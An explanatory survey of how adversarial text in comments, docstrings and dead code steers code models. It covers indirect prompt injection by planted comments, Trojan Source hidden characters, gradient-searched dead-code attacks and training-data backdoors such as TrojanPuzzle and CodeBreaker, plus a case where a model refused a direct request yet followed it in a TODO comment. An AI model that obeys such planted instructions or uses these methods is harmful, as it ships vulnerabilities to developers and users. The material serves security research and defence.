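# Adversarial payloads in comments, string literals and dead code, and how they steer code models

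## What are non-functional code regions, and how does a code model read them?

A code model is a language model that people use to write, complete, explain or judge program code, as in GitHub's completion tool, Copilot. Non-functional regions are parts of a source file that someone can change without changing what the program does. They are mostly comments, but also include docstrings (descriptions at the head of a function or module), strings with no effect on behaviour, and dead code, meaning statements that never run or whose results are never used. A code model reads these regions together with the working statements, so an attacker who inserts a fragment of text there, called a payload, may change what the model writes or what it concludes about existing code, while the program behaves exactly as before.

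A short Python function can contain all of them:

```python
def area(width, height):
    """Return the area of a rectangle."""
    # Both sides are in metres.
    "Checked against the 2019 floor plan."
    if 0:
        width = width * 100
    return width * height
```

### What Python does with each part

CPython, the standard implementation of Python, translates source text into bytecode, the low-level instructions its interpreter executes. According to the project's guide, *Compiler design*, the compiler first splits the text into tokens and parses them into a syntax tree. It then turns the tree into instructions, arranges them in a graph of possible execution paths, optimises that graph and emits the bytecode. The compiler discards the non-functional parts of `area` at different stages of this process.

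Python discards the comment first. The Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* says comments are "ignored by the syntax", and a line containing only a comment produces no end-of-line token for the parser. Python keeps the docstring. Goodger and van Rossum (2001) explain in *PEP 257*, which sets out Python's docstring conventions, that a string used as the first statement of a function becomes that function's `__doc__` attribute, which a running program can look up. The string about the floor plan is legal Python, so the parser accepts it, but because it comes second, it is not stored in any attribute of the function.

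The branch under `if 0:` cannot run, because Python treats 0 as false. Replying to a question about this construction on the Python developers' mailing list, Cannon (2015) said in *Generated Bytecode* that the optimiser removes the branch, and that no specification lists what else it removes. Annotations by gopy show that the CPython 3.14 source still calls a routine named `remove_unreachable`. Compilers for other languages do much the same. Texas Instruments' *Branch Optimizations and Control-Flow Simplification* describes a compiler that deletes unreachable code and can also delete a conditional branch when it can work out the condition in advance.

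What remains to execute is one multiplication and a return. Delete the comment, both strings and the branch, and `area(3, 4)` still gives 12.

The boundary is less clear than this example makes it look. Goodger and van Rossum recommend that a script's docstring double as its usage message, the text a user gets after typing a wrong argument. Changing the docstring in such a script changes what the user sees. According to the Python documentation's *Command line and environment*, the `-O` option removes assert statements and any code conditional on the value of `__debug__`, and `-OO` also discards docstrings. Whether a check is live or dead can therefore depend on how someone starts the program. A string that the program writes to a log also has an effect, if only on whoever reads the log.

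Some comments are instructions to tools. Python reads a comment in the first two lines that declares the file's character encoding, and many code checkers accept comments that switch off a particular warning. A branch that never runs can also affect how a program runs. CPython works out which names are local to a function before it optimises anything, so an assignment in a dead branch can make a name local and break a later line that expected a global one. This makes no difference in `area`, since `width` is already a parameter. An ordinary comment in the middle of a function is one of the clearest cases of a non-functional region.

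### What the model receives

A code model goes through none of these steps. Python's tokenizer follows the grammar and yields names, operators, numbers and strings. A model's tokenizer instead cuts any text into chunks from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word or a piece of a rare one, regardless of their role in the program. The words about metres and the floor plan become tokens in the same sequence as `return width * height`. The model receives all of this text, including the roughly three quarters of the characters in the heading and body of `area` that contribute nothing to the function's result.

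The model then works by next-token prediction. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. In *TPIA*, a paper on attacks of this kind, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) write the input as a sequence *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ and the output as the same sequence extended to *x*ₙ. No stage removes the comments, so any of the first *m* tokens, including those in comments, can change the probabilities of the later ones.

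A model's context is all the text it is given when it produces an answer. In an editor, the cursor is usually in the middle of a file, so the context includes text before and after it. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, write the finished program as *x* = *p* + *c* + *s*, where *p* is the prefix, *c* is the completion that the model supplies, and *s* is the suffix. Developers prepare models for this with fill-in-the-middle training, in which they cut a piece out of a file and have the model predict it from the text before and after. If the cursor in `area` is just after `return`, then *c* should be `width * height`, and everything Python discards is in *p*. Jenko and colleagues' attack, INSEC, adds one short comment to *p* on the line above the completion and leaves *s* unchanged.

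Products add a lot more to the context than the open file. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) divides the context into a region *D*, which the developer wrote, and an untrusted region *U* of imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples and the output of other tools. The model draws its completion from a distribution π(· | *D* ∪ *U*). Because this distribution depends on the union of the two regions, an instruction in *U* is not distinguished from one in *D* unless something outside the model marks the difference. The paper separates the model from the assistant, which is the finished product with its own standing instructions, retrieval and filters. An assistant could in principle label or strip untrusted text before the model receives it. The experiments test only models, so they don't show how much a given product would let through.

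### Who attacks, by what route, and with what knowledge

The developer is the victim here. She makes an ordinary request, such as finishing a function, and somebody else has placed a payload in the text that the model receives with it. According to Munir and colleagues, the attacker can post a snippet on a forum for people to copy, add a comment to a library that others import, commit a file to a shared repository, or supply text to another tool whose output later enters the context. Libraries offer the widest reach, since more than 100,000 other packages may depend on a single popular one. Yang and colleagues add retrieval, where an assistant searches a store of public code for relevant examples and adds them to the context. A payload on GitHub can then reach a developer who never chose to copy anything.

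Jenko and colleagues used a more intrusive method. They wrote a Visual Studio Code plug-in that alters the installed Copilot extension so that it adds the payload to every request without showing it to the developer. The attack depends on a strong assumption, that the developer has installed a malicious plug-in. As the researchers note, such a plug-in can already run arbitrary commands with the user's privileges, so its author could steal or edit the source code directly. The payload mainly helps the attacker avoid detection, because the weakness arrives as a suggestion that the developer accepts and commits under her own name.

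Attackers also have different goals. Some want the model to misjudge existing code, for example to pass a vulnerable function as safe. In the completion studies, attackers want the model to write insecure new code, and they specify that code with varying precision. Jenko and colleagues target one type of weakness at a time from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They require that completions still work and arrive as fast as before, because an obviously worse tool would attract suspicion. Yang and colleagues' attacker specifies a target position and the target code that should follow it. In one of their cases, the position is a call that sets up encryption, and the target code selects a mode that is easy to crack.

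As for knowledge, a white-box attacker has the model's weights and a black-box attacker has only its answers. The second label covers rather different situations:

- Yang and colleagues compute payloads from the weights of an open model and then try them on commercial products, including Copilot, whose weights they do not have. Success there depends on transfer, meaning that a payload works on a model other than the one the attacker computed it for.
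- Jenko and colleagues' attacker puts many queries to the target itself and keeps whatever raises the rate of insecure answers, without weights, token probabilities or even the target's tokenizer.
- Munir and colleagues' attacker does no searching at all, and need not know which model the victim uses.

The last of these uses a plain payload, written in ordinary language. The other two use automated search to produce optimised payloads, which people often cannot read.

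These attacks don't alter the model's training, whereas backdoors do. *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of 68 papers by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), describes a backdoor as a trigger that an attacker embeds during training and that causes bad behaviour when it appears later. Non-functional regions can hold these triggers too, and *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, by Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), lists docstrings and loops that never execute among the usual ones. Renaming variables is more similar to a payload attack, since it also works on a finished model and preserves the program's behaviour. But renaming rewrites the live code of one program, whereas an attacker can write a payload once and insert it into many files. A user who attacks their own model, typically to get past its refusals, has an easier task than either kind of attacker. Jenko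 and colleagues point out that such a user has nobody to hide from and can use a long prompt and run a new search for every request.

The closest related attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in material that a model reads. Munir and colleagues class their attack as a case of it, but one that leaves a lasting weakness in the victim's code, whereas most earlier work looked at wrong answers or unauthorised actions. The two categories only partly overlap. For example, Jenko and colleagues start some of their searches from a comment falsely indicating that the program has already sanitised its input (made it safe to use). The comment contains no instruction, but the model may leave out the safety step because it appears to be done.

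### What the two rates measure

Yang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 84.5% over three open models. Munir and colleagues report that six instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests) produced vulnerable outputs an average of 84.5% of the time under attack. The two figures measure different things and match by coincidence.

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and each study defines success for itself. Yang and colleagues count a success only when the generated code is functionally equivalent to the target code and in the right position, so a completion with some other serious flaw counts as a failure. A vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that a detector flags as insecure, whether or not the attacker intended the flaw. Munir and colleagues run five detectors on each completion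 and count it as vulnerable if any of them reports a weakness of medium severity or higher.

Jenko and colleagues define their vulnerability rate for a completion engine *G* as

vulRate(*G*) = E₍ₚ,ₛ₎ [ E꜀ [ **1**ᵥᵤₗ(*p* + *c* + *s*) ] ]

The function **1**ᵥᵤₗ returns 1 if the detector flags the finished program and 0 otherwise. The inner average is over completions *c* of one task, and the outer average is over tasks. The detector is CodeQL, a static analysis tool, which means it checks code automatically without running it. It checks for each type of weakness using queries written for that type, and a manual check found it 98% accurate on the test tasks.

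Sampling matters as much as the detector. Jenko and colleagues draw 100 completions per task, so a task with 60 insecure completions contributes 0.6 to the average. Munir and colleagues generate one completion per task by always taking the most probable next token, so the same task could only count as 1 or 0. Over hundreds of tasks, the two procedures may give similar or very different averages, depending on how often the model is almost evenly split between secure and insecure completions.

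Models sometimes produce the code an attacker wants even without a payload. Yang and colleagues' three models did so in 8.4% to 15.0% of trials. On Jenko and colleagues' tasks, chosen because both secure and insecure solutions would work, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct had a vulnerability rate of 22% before any attack. Munir and colleagues' baseline is much lower, at 1.7% to 5.1%, but it comes from ordinary Python exercises, while their attack tasks are small web handlers that pass user input to a sensitive operation. They acknowledge that this difference in tasks may explain part of the gap between the two conditions. Subtracting the baseline is safer when a study runs the same tasks with and without the payload. Even then, the difference only covers completions with the payload already in the context. In a real attack, the payload would also have to get there, and the developer would have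 to accept and ship the result.

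## Why does text that never runs affect the model, and why do reviewers miss it?

Programmers usually write a comment to describe the code just below it. A model trained to predict the next token in millions of source files therefore learns that a comment is good evidence about what follows. After a comment about sorting by date, a call to a sorting function becomes more likely, regardless of who wrote the comment or whether it is true. On this account, a payload uses the same learned link that makes comments helpful to a completion tool.

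### What the model learned from comments and names

Jenko and colleagues run this link backwards to get starting points for their search. They take a program with a known weakness and have the model write the comment most likely to stand on the line above it. Bayes' rule shows why such a comment might work, and when it would fail. For a comment σ and insecure code *v*,

P(*v* | σ) = P(σ | *v*) P(*v*) / P(σ)

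The method picks a σ for which P(σ | *v*) is high, but this raises the probability of the insecure code only if σ is more common before *v* than before code in general. A generic comment such as "run the query" fits the secure version equally well, so it would have little effect. At least one of the final payloads came from this method, but most came from starting comments that either named tokens from the insecure version or told the model to avoid tokens from the secure one.

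Attribution studies estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the output. In *CodeAttack*, Jha and Reddy (2023) hid one token at a time, recorded how far the model's scores for the correct output fell, and then replaced the tokens that mattered most. On PHP functions, changing an average of 2.6 tokens lowered the BLEU score of summaries written by CodeBERT, an early code model, from 19.76 to 10.88. BLEU measures overlap with a reference summary. In a separate comparison, on translating C# into Java, changing random tokens did less harm than changing the influential ones. Jha and Reddy explain this using a distinction from Casalnuovo and colleagues (2020) between code's formal channel, which machines execute, and its natural channel of names and comments, which people read. They argue that code models rely mostly on the natural channel.

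This evidence is stronger for names than for comments. The attack changes names, keywords and operators in live code, and Jha and Reddy also cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2022) that CodeBERT gives most attention to keywords and identifiers. Attention weights show which tokens a model draws on while it processes the others, but a token with a large weight can still have little effect on the answer. How much a model relies on names seems to depend on its training. CodeT5 held up better than the other models, and Jha and Reddy think this is probably because its developers had trained it to restore hidden names. All the models they tested are tiny by current standards.

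### Comments as instructions

Many payloads are written as requests, which suggests a second explanation. Developers tune most assistants to follow directions, so a tuned model may treat a comment that begins with TODO as a direction. Munir and colleagues tested this with three pairs of models. Both models in each pair had the same initial training, but only one was tuned. In every pair, the tuned model produced vulnerable code less often, by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points. The effect therefore does not depend on tuning, though Munir and colleagues did not identify which stage of training produces it.

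The comparison is weakened by the prompt used in every trial, which told the model to complete the parts marked by the comment. A tuned model that followed the payload was therefore doing what the user had asked. Tuning might make more difference, in either direction, when the prompt doesn't mention the comment.

Tuning also teaches models to refuse some requests, but this training may not extend to comments. Munir and colleagues give one example, from July 2026, outside their measured results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused when they asked it directly to let user input set administrator attributes, but it wrote the code when they put the same objective in a TODO comment inside unfinished code. They suggest that safety training mostly deals with openly forbidden content, whereas an insecure completion looks like ordinary code and gives the model no cue to refuse. The example illustrates this explanation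 but doesn't show how often such cases occur.

Jenko and colleagues offer three reasons for the success of their own attack, INSEC, as an interpretation rather than a tested result:

- The payload exploits the model's ability to follow instructions.
- Many weaknesses already lie within what the model has learned to write, so the payload only has to make them more likely.
- The payload is small enough for a capable model to ignore it where security is not at stake, and so the rest of its code still works.

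The second reason has some support from the unattacked models, which already wrote insecure code on a fair share of the tasks. The third fits the observation that larger models in one family lost less functional correctness under attack. The first is harder to separate from plain prediction. A model that has only learned to continue files can appear to obey a comment because code that matches the comment is the most likely continuation.

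None of this quite explains why unreadable strings work. Jenko and colleagues found that their optimised payloads mixed words and code with emojis and letters from several scripts. They suspect that the search partly exploits undertrained tokens, which are so rare in the training data that the model never learned a stable response to them. Plain payloads don't need this explanation, so the two kinds may work for partly different reasons.

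It is plausible that models that make better use of their context are easier to steer, but there is little evidence for it. Yang and colleagues suggest this is true of CodeGemma-7b, which produced the attackers' code least often without a payload and most often with one (86.6% of trials). But the smaller CodeGemma-2b did so almost as often with a payload (82.0%), and Munir and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility in their ten models.

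### No reliable mark of who wrote what

The explanations so far would apply equally to a comment by the developer herself. They leave open why a stranger's comment should have the same influence. Munir and colleagues' answer is that the context carries no reliable mark of provenance, that is, of where each piece of text came from. Suppose somebody adds an instruction *i* to the context in their formula π(· | *D* ∪ *U*), where *D* is the developer's text and *U* the untrusted text. Then

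(*D* ∪ {*i*}) ∪ *U* = *D* ∪ (*U* ∪ {*i*})

The left side describes a developer who typed the instruction, and the right side describes an attacker who planted it. The two contexts are identical, so π assigns the same probability to each completion.

Munir and colleagues call the missing property provenance-aware instruction handling. An assistant with it could follow directives in *D* but would treat everything in *U* as material to reason about. The boundary between the two disappears when an editor or retrieval system copies outside text into the context. They compare the result to a confused deputy, the standard security term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. When the developer makes a request as broad as finishing a file, the assistant ends up using her authority to act on a line she may never have read.

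The set notation omits the order of a real context, in which a file path or licence header near a comment can hint that the comment came from elsewhere. Models could learn to use such hints, but an attacker can fake them, so they are not reliable. Munir and colleagues placed the instruction in the same file as the code to complete. They did not test a benign request paired with a malicious comment in a separate file, so their data do not show how well models guess the comment's source in that case.

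### What automatic checks look for

Yang and colleagues argue that the usual security tools miss a payload because they look for harmful behaviour. A sandbox, for example, runs a program in isolation and records what it does, but a comment never runs, so the sandbox records nothing from a payload placed there. Sandboxes and static analysis can detect signs of conventional supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips malicious code into a package that others install.

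Munir and colleagues describe the same advantage from the attacker's side. An attacker who plants an insecure snippet has to get it past any scanner that checks imported code. Attackers have worked to disguise such snippets, as in CodeBreaker, an attack on training data. With a planted comment, there is no insecure code to detect at import, because the victim's own assistant writes it later.

At that point the weakness is ordinary live code, so static analysis gets another chance to find it. Many code checkers also read comments already, and a program that searches for suspicious phrases or characters can search comments as easily as any other text, but the difficulty is deciding what counts as suspicious.

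Yang and colleagues also compared CodeGemma-2b's internal representations of 1,640 code segments, some of which contained payloads. On a two-dimensional plot, the segments with payloads overlapped almost completely with those without. A detector trained on the full representations might still separate the two groups, because such a plot discards most of the information in the representations.

### When the screen and the file differ

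Reviewers can miss an adversarial comment because they never see it. Jenko and colleagues' plug-in hides its comment from the developer, and Munir and colleagues note that developers may not inspect every line of code they import. Munir and colleagues also assume that no security review catches the resulting weakness, citing a study by Perry and colleagues (2023) in which people with AI assistants wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. That study concerns how people treat the model's suggestions and doesn't show how often they read comments in a library.

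A reviewer may open a file and still not see everything it contains. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters that control the direction of text in lines that mix English with Hebrew or Arabic. Editors follow these controls when they display a line, but compilers generally do not. In *Trojan Source* (made public in 2021), Boucher and Anderson used this difference to write programs that look harmless on screen but do something else when they run.

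Control characters in live code usually cause a syntax error, so Boucher and Anderson put them in comments and strings, where most languages accept any character. They built working examples in 12 languages. The characters can reorder the displayed text across the end of a comment, making live code look commented out or commented-out code look live. In one Python example, a function seems to subtract money from a bank account. The word `return` appears to be part of the docstring but is actually a statement just after it, so the function stops there and the balance stays at 100, when a reviewer would expect it to fall to 50.

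Trojan Source deceives people about live code by exploiting differences between what an editor displays and what the file contains. An attacker could use the same differences to hide a payload from reviewers without changing live code, because a model receives characters in their stored order, including those that no editor displays. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) adapts the technique to GPT models that read code, using characters that reverse text, are invisible, hide other characters or imitate another letter.

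Editors usually show comments in a different colour from code, which can give such tricks away. Boucher and Anderson found that some attacks produced odd colouring in some editors. They expected most developers to overlook it, but did not test this on developers.

They warned 19 companies and projects before publication, and nine eventually committed to a fix. Much of the change came in code hosts and editors:

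- GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning on files that contain direction controls, and Atlassian, which owns the code host Bitbucket, highlights the characters in its products.
- According to Visual Studio Code's *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021), the editor began to display direction controls by default.
- Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) added highlighting for other invisible characters and for letters that resemble basic Latin ones. Its developers warned that this would not detect every attack. A separate setting controls highlighting inside comments.

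Compiler teams disagreed about whether the problem was theirs to fix. Boucher and Anderson report that Rust's compiler now rejects the characters and that GCC, a widely used C compiler, warns about their misuse by default, but that the Java team thought code editors should handle the problem.

GitHub also helped them look for earlier uses by searching more than a billion commits from January to mid-October 2021 for unclosed direction controls in comments and strings. The search found 7,444 commits. About 98.8% of the results were false positives, many of them probably produced by tools that insert the characters to fix the direction of text. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and a demonstration inside a security tool. A text search can therefore find this technique in a very large collection of code, but somebody still has to separate the harmless cases from the others.

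More recent warnings cover models. In May 2025 GitHub (2025) began warning about hidden Unicode text more generally, because it may be interpreted differently from how it looks, "especially by AI". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) still lists Trojan Source among the threats to coding agents, which run commands as well as write code. A person who approves an agent's request for administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one on the screen.

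### Would a reviewer notice a visible payload?

Character warnings don't catch a payload written in ordinary letters. The example that Yang and colleagues publish from their attack on Copilot contains only Latin letters and spaces, so it has to look unimportant to go unnoticed.

Yang and colleagues say that human inspection is currently the only feasible way to detect their attack. They measure stealth by counting the payload's tokens and characters, assuming that these counts determine whether the victim notices it. Their payloads have 12 tokens by default, which is short enough that they could pass for the remains of an old edit or a note that meant something to its author. They also argue that a reader who notices an unreadable payload still won't know what it is for. Both points are reasonable, but a character count doesn't measure how people would react.

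The other two attack studies don't fill this gap. Jenko and colleagues judge stealth mainly by whether completions still work and arrive quickly, which makes sense when the plug-in keeps the comment off the screen. Munir and colleagues had no human participants. The claim that reviewers would miss a visible payload therefore rests mostly on the payload's length.

There are good reasons to think strange comments are easy to spot. Yang and colleagues concede that their payloads lack fluency and do not look fully natural in context. Jenko and colleagues' strings would stand out even more if a reviewer could see them, since few English-language projects have comments that combine emojis with several alphabets. Visual Studio Code's restricted mode, meant for code from unknown sources, highlights every character outside the basic Latin set. A plain payload reads like a normal comment, but it has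 to convey its aim in words a reviewer can understand. Munir and colleagues state the insecure objective openly in their comments, and did not measure how vague a comment could be and still work. A careful reviewer who opens the file could therefore notice either kind of payload.

Research on how programmers read code offers only indirect evidence about why reviewers miss these payloads. Jha and Reddy cite an eye-tracking study by Rodeghero and colleagues (2014), in which programmers summarising code concentrated on function calls and informative names and skimmed structural parts such as loops. Security reviewers have a different task and may read differently.

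Jha and Reddy also ran a small test in which three people who knew Java and C# tried to tell original code from altered code in a mixed set of 50 samples. On average, the annotators judged 72.1% of the samples to be original. Jha and Reddy do not give separate figures for the altered samples, but if these made up half the set, the annotators must have judged at least 44% of them original. The annotators also rated the altered code easy to understand, at 4.14 out of 5.

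These alterations changed names and operators, so the result applies only loosely to comments. In a separate check, human annotators found only 60% of the altered Java samples and 70% of the altered C# samples syntactically valid. A compiler would have rejected the rest, but it would have accepted an equally strange string inside a comment.

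## How did attacks through dead code and docstrings begin?

Early attacks through dead code, from 2019 onwards, targeted models that labelled programs and did not write code. These models were small by current standards, and newer ones have replaced them all, so the success rates are a poor guide to how vulnerable today's tools are. Later attackers still use the same methods, searching with a model's gradients or its answers for a fragment that doesn't change the program's behaviour.

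### A variable that nothing uses

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code2vec, a model that reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name. They presented the work at OOPSLA, a programming-languages conference, in November 2020. Their attack, DAMP, either renames an existing variable or declares a new one at the end of the method. Only the new declaration is dead code, because no statement uses the variable. The attack also checks that the new name doesn't clash with an existing one, so the method works as before.

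That leaves only the name to choose. In ordinary training, developers adjust a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Yefet and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input. They wrote the variable's name as a vector *v* with one entry for each name in the model's vocabulary, 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. One step towards a target label *t* is

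*v*′ = *v* − η ∇ᵥ *J*(θ, *c*, *t*)

where *J* is the loss, θ the weights, *c* the code and η the step size. The result is a mixture of names, so the attack takes the name with the largest entry, inserts it and runs the model again. If the prediction hasn't changed as intended, it repeats the step from the new name. The whole search took a few seconds at most. An attacker who would accept any wrong label uses the correct label in place of *t* and moves in the opposite direction, so that the loss rises.

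In one published example, code2vec predicted the name "sort" for a sorting method with a probability of 98.5%. After the attack added one unused integer variable, it predicted "escape" with a probability of 100%. Across the methods that code2vec had originally named correctly, adding an unused variable with a name chosen using gradients caused a wrong prediction about 78% of the time. Random names worked 45% of the time with the same number of tries, so the model was fragile even without gradients. Causing a particular wrong prediction was much harder. The success rate ranged from 2% to 77% across ten target labels and was below 20% for eight of them. The abstract's higher figures, 94% for any wrong prediction and up to 89% for a chosen one, come from renaming existing variables, which changes the code in several places at once.

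Yefet and colleagues found a few declarations that worked in several methods, but most did not, and they saw little sign of transfer between models. Deleting unused variables before the model reads the code would stop this version of the attack, although no tool can recognise unreachable code in every case. Yefet and colleagues also tested a defence that replaces the variable name least like its neighbours with a placeholder. It cut the success rate of the dead-code attack from more than three quarters to about 3%, and lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by about 2%. The attacker in this test did not know about the defence.

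Researchers disagree about how widely the method applies. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) says it works only on models that encode names as vectors of this kind, which would exclude CodeBERT and CodeT5. Yefet and colleagues say it works on any neural model, because looking up a name in a table is mathematically the same as multiplying the table by such a vector. The obstacle with those two models may be practical, because they can split one name into several tokens.

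### Choosing the place as well as the fragment

DAMP always put its declaration at the end of the method. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, made the position part of the search. They listed the sites where an edit was possible, allowed at most *k* edits, and wrote the altered program as

*P*′ = (1 − *z*) · *P* + *z* · *u*, with *z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ ≤ *k*

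Here *P* is the original sequence of tokens, *z* has a 1 at each site to edit and a 0 elsewhere, and *u* holds the new token for each site. The attack looks for the *z* and *u* that make the model's prediction worst. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers let the entries take any value between 0 and 1, followed the gradient, and converted the result back into definite choices. Their best version improved *z* and *u* in turn. It also averaged the loss over small random shifts, because the raw loss changed too abruptly for its gradient to be reliable.

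The search could use six kinds of edit. Four replaced existing tokens, mostly names. Another inserted a print statement, and the last inserted a dead statement behind an if-condition. The attack chose the words in the condition, while the statement behind it did not affect the surrounding code. A print statement changes what a program displays, so it is not strictly dead code.

With five edits per function, the attack made a small model mispredict 51.7% of the name tokens it had previously predicted correctly for Python functions. The best earlier attack, which chose where to edit at random, made it mispredict 37.5%. Both figures combine all six kinds of edit, so they don't show how much the dead code contributed. Random edits at random sites had no effect, in contrast to the 45% that Yefet and colleagues got from random names. Their random attack could try several names on each method and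 keep any that worked, which may explain part of the difference.

### Working from answers alone

Both of these attacks need gradients from the target model or a similar one. Attackers without access to gradients could insert fixed, hand-written patterns, such as a loop that begins `while(false)`. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) describes CARROT, a 2022 attack, as working this way.

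DIP, published in 2023, chooses its dead code automatically. According to Chen and colleagues, it first uses CodeBERT to find the positions in a program where an insertion is likely to do the most harm. It then collects candidate statements from other code, picks the one that causes the least disturbance, and wraps it in an unused variable, so the program still compiles and behaves as before. Because CodeBERT stands in for the target model, the choice of position depends on the two models having similar weak points.

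DIP's main advance was that it needs only the target model's final answer. In Yang and colleagues' survey of adversarial attacks on code models, more than a dozen black-box attacks rely on the target's confidence scores, and only DIP works without them. This makes DIP more relevant to commercial products, which may not reveal their scores.

Researchers still use dead code in this way. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) prompts a language model to write one to four inert lines for each block of a program, and aims to make them look like a developer's own edits. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* had criticised earlier attacks, particularly dead-code insertion, for producing unnatural code. However, the new lines are inert only if the language model follows its instructions, whereas adding an unused variable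 with a fresh name never changes what the program does.

### Transfer to large language models

By 2023 developers were using models thousands of times larger than these early targets. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the old attacks still worked on these larger models. They used the method of Srikant and colleagues to compute up to five edits to each of 1,000 Python functions, targeting a model with 48 million parameters. They then asked five large language models to choose each function's name from a list of 500.

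The researchers counted only the functions that each model had named correctly before the edits. GPT-4 misnamed 21.0% of these afterwards, and GPT-3.5 misnamed 29.5%. CodeLlama had the highest rate, 53.3%, but it had named only 9% of the original functions correctly, and the researchers advise caution about its results.

Edits that took little compute to find on a small model could therefore cause errors in a much larger one. It is less clear that the optimisation itself transferred, because the study did not compare these edits with random ones, and any clutter might have confused the models somewhat. The functions were also in the small model's input format, without indentation and with names split into separate words, so they did not look like code in an editor.

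Zhang and colleagues tried three simple defences that change only the prompt:

- They added examples of altered functions with their correct names.
- They told the model to remove false branches and print statements before naming the function.
- They had GPT-4 write that instruction itself, after showing it examples and a description of the possible edits.

| Model | No defence | Examples | Hand-written instruction | GPT-4's instruction |
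|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.5% | 30.2% | 24.7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 25.1% | 9.7% | 19.2% | not tested |
| Claude-2 | 23.0% | 10.9% | 21.0% | not tested |

GPT-4's instruction worked best and did little harm, since GPT-4 still named about 95% of the unaltered functions correctly. But the defender had to know in advance what kinds of edit to expect, and nobody adapted the attack to the new prompt. Letting the models answer "I don't know" was less useful. GPT-3.5 gave that answer for 83% of the altered functions but also for 28% of the original set, and GPT-4 never gave it.

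### Poisoned training files

To plant a backdoor, attackers add a fragment of dead code to some of the training examples and give those examples the wrong answer. They can use almost any fragment as the trigger, whereas Yefet and colleagues had to search for a name that code2vec already reacted to.

Schuster and colleagues (2021) attacked code completion models by putting insecure code into files that developers might use for training. The insecure code was easy to detect. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *TrojanPuzzle* and found that a single rule in Semgrep, a static analysis tool, caught every poisoned file.

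The first attack, COVERT, puts the whole poisoned file inside a docstring, where static analysis tools generally don't look. Hiding only the insecure line there would have taught the model to write that line only in docstrings. A plain text search could still find the line, so the second attack, TrojanPuzzle, leaves out the most suspicious word in it.

In one test, the word missing from the poisoned insecure call was "render", which also appears in an import line near the top of most files of the relevant kind. The attackers made 16 copies of each poisoned docstring, each with a different random word in place of "render" in both the import line and the insecure call. From these copies, the model learned to repeat the word from the import line in the call. When a developer's file contained the real import line, the model could then write the complete insecure call with "render", even though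 no poisoned file had contained it.

Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open completion model, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned. They counted a success if at least one of ten suggestions contained the target code. Averaged over four types of weakness, the success rate was 41.9% with the insecure code in plain view, 41.3% with COVERT and 20.4% with TrojanPuzzle, compared with about 4% before fine-tuning. Moving the poison into docstrings with COVERT therefore barely lowered the success rate. One success in ten suggestions is a lenient test, though, since a developer may look only at the first.

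Adding clean data made little difference. When the researchers doubled the training set but kept the same 160 poison files, TrojanPuzzle's rate was 20.0%. On a 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, COVERT reached 34.6% and TrojanPuzzle 18.5%.

### CodeBreaker's objection to comments

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, argue that comments and docstrings are a poor place to hide poison because developers can strip them from the files before training. This is a real weakness, but stripping comments also removes material that is useful for code suggestion, as shown by industry and academic work that Aghakhani and colleagues cite.

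Yan and colleagues put more weight on what happens after training. However well the attacker hides the poison, the model still writes the insecure code openly, where static analysis can flag it. Aghakhani and colleagues had deliberately left this check out of their study because an attacker may want something that no scanner would flag. For example, a cloud company could poison a model to recommend the company's libraries over a rival's.

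CodeBreaker, Yan and colleagues' own attack, puts the poison in live code and has GPT-4 disguise it. GPT-4 rewrites the insecure code repeatedly, and the attack scores each version as

fitness = (1 − *d*) × *e*

where *d* is the distance between the syntax trees of the old and new versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *e* is the number of static analysis tools, out of three, that fail to flag the new one. Versions that escape all three go on to two further tools. A model trained on the survivors learns to write the disguised code, so scanners can miss it in the output as well. The attack gets around the objection by giving up non-functional regions as the place for the insecure code.

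An attacker who poisons training data has to get files into that data and past any filtering. Yan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could inflate a repository's popularity to help with this. The attacker then has to wait for somebody to train a model on the files, and cannot correct the poison afterwards. But the attacker may not need to touch the victim's project, because ordinary code such as a common import line can act as the trigger. An inference-time attacker, who works on a finished model, has to get a payload into the context of the victim's request, but can test and improve it on an existing model first.

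### What was still missing

Most early attacks on trained models could only cause mistakes. A wrongly predicted method name does little damage, but the same trick could do serious harm against a model that screens for malware.

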